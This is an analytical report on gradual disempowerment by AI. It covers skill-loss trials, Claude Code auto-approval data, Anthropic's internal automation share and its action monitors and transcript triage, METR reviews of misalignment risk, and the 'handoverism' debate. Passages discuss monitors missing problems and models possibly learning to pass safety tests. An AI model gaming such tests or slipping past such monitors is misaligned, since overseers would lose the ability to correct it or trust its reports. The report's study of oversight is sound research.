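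### Learning the skills that checking needs

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the skills that people need to check AI-written code. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 50 per cent and the group without AI scored 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, which makes Claude and supported the work through its fellowship programme. The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code fails. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. They also reported learning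 more than the AI group, so participants had some sense of the difference.

The overall averages combine people who worked in very different ways. Four people who handed all the coding to the AI averaged 39 per cent, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent, though these groups are too small to prove much. In a failed pilot study, 35 per cent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

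Bastani and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in a larger trial of about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Some practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 and others without it. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), those with access did 48 per cent better than the others during practice, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without GPT-4. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) notes that a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss.

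### When AI improved learning

Some trials, however, have found that access to AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. They allowed AI in some rooms and banned it in others. On a test straight afterwards, without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays unaided.

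The students with AI spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. Most used the chatbot to explain things. The 9 per cent of AI users who had it do the work for them did well on the first essay, but that advantage was gone a week later. Students who had used AI guessed its average effect on their scores fairly accurately, while students who had not overestimated it.

Much of the disagreement with the Trio trial may arise because Shen and Tamkin told people to finish as fast as they could, while Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same fixed period to learn. AI seems to help people who use the saved effort to understand the material. Most offices would rather use it to produce more, so the Trio trial is probably the better model of delegation at work. Experience may matter too. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting tool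 improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of juniors, the people a profession needs to train.

### From weaker skill to more reliance

The last step of the loop has the least support. Less skilled people catch fewer errors, as Dissanayake's beginners did. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior health workers agree with wrong AI advice more often than specialists, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. But these people were less skilled to begin with. To test the loop, researchers would have to weaken a skill through AI use and then measure whether the same people handed more of the next task to the AI. Liu and colleagues did not test the second part, because they removed the AI and never offered it again.

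People who notice they are losing skills could also respond by practising. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment. One said, "my coding skills are getting rusty", and another said that people who avoided the tools would fall behind those who used them. Both could see the downside, but for the second, the pressure to keep up outweighed it. Kulveit and colleagues would predict this, though two interviews are only an illustration.

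### Getting people to check again

Money and quick feedback help people reject faulty AI advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, half could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected faulty advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other half, PsyPost reports. In the other set of experiments, payment also restored some of the missing "I don't know" answers. This suggests that much of the early damage is to people's willingness to check, which is easier to restore than skill. Still, the group given bonuses and feedback accepted most of the faulty advice, and an office that could immediately tell whether its reviewers were right would have little need for them.

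Visible failures can also make people check more carefully, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues gave each participant two tasks in which the agent's code failed the automatic checks, and participants readily recognised the problem. They then caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but 1 of 11 that came after one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall a visible failure did not improve later detection, so the speed of the decline is uncertain. The result does fit the older finding that people pay less attention after a steady run of good performance. It also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for monitoring that calls a person in, since people responded well to alarms. Such monitoring depends on a check that can raise the alarm, and no check covered the silent defects.

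Designs meant to help people check AI work have had mixed results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes studies in which people checked more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were easier to see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy barely changed, so confidence is a poor guide to whether such a design works. In a trial of 552 adults judging health claims, reported in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), showing people the evidence before the AI's answer gave no detectable advantage when they judged new claims alone about eight days later.

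### Minutes and years

The claim about gradual disempowerment concerns years, but these experiments lasted minutes to weeks. Liu's participants worked for about 15 minutes and Shen and Tamkin's for about an hour, while Contractor and Reyes followed up after a week. *Verification Learning Theory* reports a four-week study in which people's unaided accuracy on new claims fell, but the study had no comparison group. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed students for seven weeks and found that whether early gains lasted depended on how later practice with AI was organised.

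Short trials could mislead in either direction. A drop of six points after 15 minutes might grow with daily use, or it might vanish after a few practice problems. Newer AI systems also make fewer mistakes than those in the trials. By Dell'Acqua's reasoning, this means people will check them less, though there is also less need to check for ordinary errors. And the trials mostly measured how well people learned something new or performed just after losing help. None took professionals who had mastered a job over ten years, gave half of them AI for two years, and then tested them all without it.

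Evidence over longer periods comes from workplaces, where AI use was not randomly assigned. For example, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code over seven months, and found that approvals rose while comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent.

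## Records of how much is handed to AI in real use

The reviewers in Yu and colleagues' seven-month study were doing their ordinary jobs, a condition no laboratory trial can reproduce. Records of AI use in ordinary work are scarce. Most show how much people hand over to AI, some show how closely people watch it, and very few show whether people could take the work back.

### The figures the theory needs

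Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output separately from labour's and capital's, as well as how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems and how much money these systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much of the most widely read, watched and heard material is made by people, and how many people have close relationships with AI systems. For politics, they would track how complex laws have become, as a rough guide to whether a person can still understand them, and how large a part AI plays in courts, policy and security forces.

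Few of these figures exist.

| Proposed measure | What exists at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI's share of output, as a category of its own | No official series, though statistical offices publish labour's share |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes | No general count, but one AI developer publishes a related figure for its own research |
| Spending by AI systems without supervision | No public total |
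| Share of widely consumed culture that people make | No agreed count |
| Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | Studies of chatbot conversations, usually covering one company's users |
| AI's role in courts, policy and security forces | No regular measure |

Even a better count would not by itself separate AI that makes people more capable from AI that displaces their influence, a problem Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. Two law firms might both report that AI drafts 80 per cent of their contracts, but the lawyers at one decide what each contract should achieve and rewrite the clauses that matter, while those at the other simply sign the drafts. Only the second firm's lawyers have lost much influence over their contracts.

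Claims Journal (2025) gave an early figure for business use, reporting that 77 per cent of companies' use of Claude through Anthropic's programming interface followed automation patterns, often "full task delegation". Companies use that interface to build Claude into their own software, so a high share is unsurprising. The figure covers their use of one product, not how much of their total work they have handed over. Since January 2026, Anthropic (2026) has tracked AI autonomy as one of five measures in its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, which at least provides a baseline for later figures.

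### Letting an agent work alone

The most detailed record of people giving an AI system more freedom to act is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of its programming agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on auto-approval to let it act without asking. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. According to jc-aiwiki, a site with notes on the study, interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns (single stretches of the agent's work) among users with about ten sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users.

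Between October 2025 and January 2026, the agent's longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. An ordinary user would not have noticed the increase, so this is a small, well-measured case of a change that feels continuous. The increase also continued smoothly as new models came out, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that people were giving the agent less freedom than it could already handle.

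Anthropic describes the shift towards auto-approval as "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some of the rise may come from users learning how to set up the product as they had always wanted it. There is also a selection effect, because people who reach 750 sessions are those who found the agent worth using.

A rise in auto-approval does not necessarily mean a decline in oversight, because approving every action is a poor way to check an agent if people stop reading the requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approved 93 per cent of requests. We can't tell from that figure alone whether nearly all the actions were fine or nobody was checking them. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in an August 2026 paper that repeated requests may wear down people's attention, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could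 Erode Human Influence* (2026).

Suppose an agent takes one harmful step during a long job. A tired user who has to approve hundreds of steps stops the harmful one 20 per cent of the time. Another user lets the agent run, reviews its work carefully every so often, and notices the harm 60 per cent of the time, but only after it has happened. These numbers are invented. If a fraction *u* of the damage can be undone, the first user prevents 0.2 of the expected harm and the second prevents 0.6 × *u*, so the second prevents more whenever over a third of the damage is reversible. Most mistakes in version-controlled code meet that condition, but a payment to a fraudster or an email to the wrong client does not.

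The rise in interruptions fits this account, since a user who no longer approves steps in advance has to intervene afterwards. It also fits less comforting accounts, such as that experienced users may give the agent harder jobs, on which it goes wrong more often. No number in the study, including the 9 per cent interruption rate, measures how many mistakes people missed. Researchers would have to plant errors in real work to measure that, as they did in the trials.

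### Handing over judgement

People also ask chatbots what to believe and what to do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to count how often this goes too far. They ran an automated classifier on about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for cases where the AI might leave someone with false beliefs, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. Two of the team, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

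Severe potential to distort a person's beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. The rate was about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild forms were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. On a service with a hundred million conversations a day, 1 in 1,300 would be about 77,000 conversations daily. These rates measure only the potential for distortion, because the classifier could see the conversation but usually not what the person did next.

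The rate of moderate and severe cases rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. The researchers could not say why. Both the models and their users changed over that year. Users may also have become more willing to talk to a chatbot about personal troubles, and most of these cases arise in such conversations.

Users gave these conversations better ratings than ordinary ones. But they gave worse ratings than usual when there were signs that they had acted on the AI's judgement, for instance by sending a partner a message it had written and then regretting it. People who seemed to have taken on false beliefs still rated the conversations well. If a company learns by releasing a chatbot and improving it according to what users like, low ratings will help it find advice that people regret, but people who never find out that they were misled will keep giving it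 good ratings.

The study covers exchanges between one person and one chatbot, and it doesn't show anyone losing a say in how society is run. It comes close to one of the measures Kulveit and colleagues list, the depth of people's relationships with AI, and would be much more useful if it were repeated every year.

### Doctors, and twenty companies

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied skill loss in experts who had used AI for three months, longer than in the short trials. They followed four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps during colonoscopy. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the tool arrived, the centres used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare how the doctors performed without AI before the tool was introduced and after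 they had got used to it.

The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one growth that could turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 before the tool was introduced to 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This is the best evidence so far that routine use of AI can weaken experts' skills, but it is limited. The study didn't assign some doctors to use AI and others to go without, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the decline. The number of examinations also rose sharply, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI, and busier doctors may find less. The study doesn't show whether the skill comes back with practice. Still, offices lack a measure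 like the detection rate. Hospitals recorded it before AI arrived and kept recording it on days without AI, so the study could detect a decline that no single doctor would have noticed.

Most workplaces can only report how people now spend their workday. EconoTimes describes an April 2026 report by a Massachusetts Institute of Technology working group that studied more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. In the uses of AI that the group examined, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. The group found no consistent pattern in whether the jobs needed more skill or less.

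Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into supervision, and Bainbridge warned about the same shift in 1983, so the shift alone favours neither side. The lack of a pattern in skills is mild evidence against the simplest pessimistic view, that every use of AI makes the worker less able. But it concerns the skills a job requires, and Bainbridge was worried about whether workers keep their skills.

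### AI research inside the developers

Delegation has gone furthest in the companies that build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Staff were also correcting or taking over from Claude less and less often, which could be because Claude was improving or because people were checking less. Anthropic cites success rates as evidence of improvement, but another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded.

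In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* went further, giving figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power. It rates AI's role in research on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from 0, where no AI is involved, to 5, where AI needs no people. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

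IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. The measure of Anthropic's reliance on Claude therefore depends on Claude's own assessments. An outside group could have human raters repeat the exercise on a sample to see whether this affects the results.

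By August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work measured and worked fully alone on none of it. More than 90 per cent was at least a collaboration between people and AI. The share that Claude led was below 1 per cent in February, according to IT之家, or 1 per cent in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story. Either way, it rose by about 25 points in half a year or less, which is at least about four points a month. In the earlier example of the shifting baseline, a change at that rate sets off the alarm within three months, even for people who compare the present only with the past year. Anthropic did notice the rise and published the chart that shows it.

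Human oversight is spread thinly. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, KSL reports. An automated monitor checks each action before it happens. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. Other automated checks look at finished work. They flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and pass roughly the 50 most urgent to people, according to IT之家, so people read about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts.

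In principle this is the kind of monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It works if the ranking is good. A serious problem that the system ranked sixtieth would not reach a person this way, and the published numbers don't show how often that happens.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, which the paper calls "meta-work". One employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

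### Delegating a task and automating a process

Narayanan, posting as aisnakeoil, disagreed with the many readers who took the chart of automation levels as a sign that AI was about to start improving itself without people. He argued that handing over a task does not automate it, and that automating tasks does not automate the whole process they belong to. Even automating the whole process, he said, may not speed up progress, let alone lead to AI that builds its own successors in a runaway loop.

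He cites programming as a precedent. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, software output would surge and programmers would be out of work. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need people, they ship software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects the same at Anthropic as the share of AI-led work rises towards 100 per cent. He thinks AI can do anything that people understand well enough to write down as a task, and people will do the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but still essential.

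Narayanan thinks this human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control. They don't have to check every task, as long as the process brings them in often enough and companies invest in helping them understand the process. He again makes an exception for recursive self-improvement, where he thinks people could lose control. He would rather governments regulate that than how much computing a company uses.

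His distinction is sound, and it shows why 26 per cent led by AI is very different from 26 per cent outside human control. But the human bottleneck may not last, even though it is useful. Suppose a research process needs 100 hours, ten of them for human judgement, and AI makes the other 90 hours of work ten times faster. The process now takes 19 hours, more than half of them human. Removing human judgement would now more than double the speed, whereas before it would have saved only a tenth of the time. Each improvement in AI means that keeping people in the process slows it down proportionally more, and a company with rivals will feel more pressure to remove them than one without.

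In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects people to stop writing code and only review it, until review becomes the bottleneck. It sees judgement about which problems matter and which results to trust as the strongest remaining human advantage, and it has tested whether Claude is catching up there too. Its researchers collected 129 moments when a person had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion beat the person's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The moments were chosen because the person had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

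According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the outside evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year before. That is a big change, but well short of a runaway loop. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust it for much of the rest. More generally, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, outsiders' knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

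### What a calm record is worth

Whether the absence of a catastrophe so far justifies handing so much to AI depends on why none has happened. An AI system might cause no disaster because it has no tendency to, because people and monitors stop it, or because it isn't capable enough. If it isn't capable enough, its record doesn't show that a more capable system would be safe, just as an excellent safety record in a car that can't go faster than ten miles an hour doesn't show that the driver is ready for the motorway.

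*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines Anthropic's judgment that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also concluded, from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have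 vetoed it but removed nothing.

If these months were quiet mainly because the AI had limited ability, they add almost no evidence about a more able model. The same doubt applies to METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which based its confidence partly on the public having used Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence about Opus 4.6, but it may be little evidence about a more able model.

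By November the safety margin looked thinner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor, so a lack of recorded problems may partly reflect what monitors can no longer detect. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

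The calm still shows that people can delegate a great deal of work to current AI systems without disaster, which many would once have doubted. Even the alarming incidents of 2026 stopped short of catastrophe. But an office manager who checks less because there have been "no major incidents" is drawing a conclusion that METR's reviewers, who had seen the internal evidence, did not draw.

### Drift or plan

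Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, points out that AI companies have announced that they intend to hand AI research over to AI. This explains the loss of control in that field more simply than a series of small steps that nobody adds up. OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The share of its research computing spent on running coding models for its own staff rose a hundredfold in six months. Piper writes that OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI systems to do most of the work of developing better AI, while people read the results, review AI-written reports and try to confirm that the AI is still on task. She argues that there isn't enough human attention to watch as many agents as the companies want to run.

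Her title goes further than these documents do. Both companies plan for people to do a smaller share of the research but say people should stay in control of it. In a September statement that Narayanan quotes, OpenAI said that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. It said the decision to go ahead should depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that such self-improvement is not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for and might raise the risk of people losing control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown, and Anthropic expects its automation figures to change if one happens.

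Until then the figures keep rising. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply to a critic who listed the 26 per cent among his reasons to doubt the company. Amodei answered that this and several other items were ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown. He may be right about the dates, but his answer also shows how a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months can become normal inside the company that published it.

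Piper thinks the public doesn't know that AI companies plan to reduce the human role in AI research, and would try to stop them if it did. Her evidence for the plan is good, since it comes from the companies. Her claim about the public is her impression, and surveys are a better guide to what the public thinks.

### The dispute over "handoverism"

Some people in the industry expect AI to take over the running of human affairs. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, calls this view "handoverism". An employee of a large AI laboratory told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other once superintelligence arrived, and he thought superintelligence could no longer be stopped. His greatest fear was that everyone would die. Teslo, who had been in San Francisco for three weeks, found this view common there.

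Teslo cites Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. She asks how anyone could ever be sure enough, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would have agreed to this. She also cautions that building a technology doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects, so the views of people in the laboratories are much weaker evidence of what will happen than of what they believe.

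Axios reported on 25 November that top AI executives were pushing back against a view it called common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes "top AI executives" to largely mean OpenAI and calls the framing uncharitable, because anyone who uses a coding agent hands over some decisions. Amodei rejected the charge, and Mowshowitz thinks his reply matches his other public statements. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, also denied that there was a "silent consensus" for handover, as the policy writer Dean Ball had put it. OpenAI's leaders gave their own answer in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people.

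Both companies therefore reject handover in public. Mowshowitz objects that rejecting it isn't a plan. He looked at a proposal by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, to keep people in control by using AI to monitor AI, with trustworthy systems always ahead of untrustworthy ones. Barak thinks the present course would end in a quick loss of control. His proposal needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz believes every alternative to handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. His survey of other people's plans can't support so strong a conclusion, since someone may still come up with a good one.

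During the dispute, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that organisations, whatever their original goal, end up speeding up AI and giving more of themselves to it. Kulveit and colleagues make the same argument about competition, but roon works for one of the competing companies and wasn't trying to support that argument.

Resignation of this kind is a different failure from not noticing. A clerk who hasn't realised that nobody reads the refusals any more can learn it from a chart, and may be shocked enough to put a reviewer back. The employee Teslo met already knows the direction and expects it to be permanent, and he keeps working because he believes stopping would change nothing. Fixed baselines and yearly yes-or-no questions can't help him, but an agreement that also bound his employer's rivals might, because it would remove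 his reason for thinking restraint is pointless. Teslo says some people in San Francisco feel they can't stop on their own and want an outside force to stop them.

Both failures can happen at once. A small group can plan the change openly while most people, who don't read company research posts, experience it as one more year of slightly better software. In that case the public could still notice in time, but only if someone outside the companies is measuring how much work is handed to AI. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research, which studies the risk of AI systems deceiving people, has called on governments to require reports on how much of the work of building AI the companies have automated. Such reports would do little for people who have given up unless governments were willing to act on them.

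## Surveys and votes: whether the public is lulled

Piper guesses that the public would object to the companies' plans if it knew about them. According to the argument about felt continuity, the public will be quieter because it will see nothing in any given month worth objecting to. American polls from 2026 mostly contradict that prediction.

The newest survey is from AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in late September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54 per cent of Republicans.

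Other pollsters worded the question differently and got similar answers. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 60 per cent of registered voters in January said the use of AI was moving too quickly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the 5,119 adults surveyed in February by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, said AI was advancing too quickly. In May, YouGov (2026) got 71 per cent.

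Two pollsters came closer to asking whether the transition feels gradual. In a March poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, a pollster writes that people say "by huge margins" that AI is transforming life as we know it rather than only tinkering at the edges. People don't seem to think that little is happening, though their own lives could still feel much the same from week to week.

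### Worry that stopped rising

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table compares the share who are more concerned than excited, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, with the share of adults who told Pew they used ChatGPT.

| Year | More concerned than excited: all adults | Aged 18–29 | Aged 50–64 | Use ChatGPT |
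|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% | |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% | |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% | 44% |

Concern jumped by 14 points in the year after ChatGPT appeared and then stayed level, although AI has improved far more in the three years since that jump than it had up to that point. A shifting baseline would produce roughly this pattern during a steady advance. But people would also give the same answers if they had made up their minds in 2023 and seen no reason to change them.

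Concern has fallen in one age group and risen in another, which makes it harder to tell whether the public is being lulled. Among people aged 50 to 64, it has fallen every year since 2023, by a total of 12 points, so they may be getting used to AI. Among adults under 30 it has risen, and for the first time most of them are more concerned than excited. Younger people also use AI more (57 per cent of those under 50 use ChatGPT, against 28 per cent of older adults), so familiarity has not calmed them. Figures for a single age group are less reliable than the national ones, but these two changes are large.

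Worry about jobs has kept growing. In June 2026, 71 per cent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Among adults under 30 the figure rose from 61 to 73 per cent.

### Worried, and using it more

The worry has not slowed adoption. Between April and November 2025, the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 to 38 per cent, and the share using it daily at work rose from 15 to 23 per cent, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

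Gottfried and colleagues' figures may explain why people can be well aware of the risk and still hand over more control to AI. Thirty per cent of adults say chatbots help their productivity and 5 per cent say they hurt it. Over the next 20 years, 40 per cent expect AI to be bad for society and 16 per cent expect it to be good. For themselves, 31 per cent expect it to be bad and 23 per cent good. People are therefore less pessimistic about AI's effect on themselves than on society, and someone who gives up a useful tool loses its benefits while barely changing the overall outcome.

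People sometimes use AI without deciding to. Sixty per cent of adults say they read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, and another 10 per cent aren't sure whether they do.

### What people say about control

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, 17 per cent were comfortable with the control they had, and 21 per cent were unsure. According to New Space Economy (2025), which summarises Pew's results, 57 per cent felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and 13 per cent felt they had a good deal. Nearly three-quarters were still willing to let AI help with everyday tasks at least a little, though only 13 per cent would let it help a lot.

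About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. This is weaker evidence of support for oversight than it seems, because respondents could call everything on the list important without choosing between goals. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most said it about the environment and the economy. "Human control" is also ambiguous. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) introduces the finding with the risk that powerful models evade control and hurt humanity, which is an abrupt takeover. Respondents were not asked whether a person should read every refusal of a benefit claim, which bears on gradual loss of control.

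Open questions are a better guide to what is on people's minds. Pew asked the 57 per cent who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. New Space Economy reports that 27 per cent of them mentioned the weakening of human abilities and connections, 17 per cent a loss of human control, and 9 per cent jobs. So about one adult in ten brought up control without prompting, and about one in seven brought up weakened abilities. Both concerns are close to those Kulveit and colleagues describe, and more people raised them than raised jobs, though only a minority of adults raised either.

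People may be less prepared for what comes next than their worry suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. In spring 2026 it asked when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2037 from the public. Yet when forecasting the length of task AI would manage by the end of 2026, the public gave a median of three hours, close to the experts' 3.4. The public's two forecasts together imply that AI would need about ten years to get from three-hour tasks to eight-hour ones. At the doubling time of three to four months that METR has measured for tasks AI completes half the time, that would take about half a year.

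Few people are familiar with software benchmarks, so these medians are rough. But they suggest that people can think AI is advancing too fast today and still expect it to slow down, so the public could be surprised by its progress even though it is worried.

### The odds that experts give

Expert surveys provide little evidence about gradual disempowerment itself, because the best-known question combines it with extinction. In 2023, researchers asked people who had published at major AI conferences for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, so a minority gave much higher figures. It also reports that people attending a Harvard event on the subject gave a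 median answer of between 40 and 60 per cent to an adapted version of the question.

AI safety leaders fall in between. In February 2026, 59 of them gave a median probability of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent, according to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. The differences between these groups mostly reflect who was surveyed. One commenter objected that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for their views and represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking in the field.

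The leaders also disagreed about what the question meant, so a single percentage can't reflect all their interpretations. One put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not call an outcome disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence. A third asked how far most people are "in control of what we spend our time doing even today".

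An older paper, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, came closer to separating the routes. It asked 75 researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". One scenario was the first half of Christiano's story, in which society gets better and better at pursuing the wrong measurements. The median answers for the five were all between 10 and 12.5 per cent, so researchers as a group thought this slow route about as likely as each of the other four, though individuals disagreed widely.

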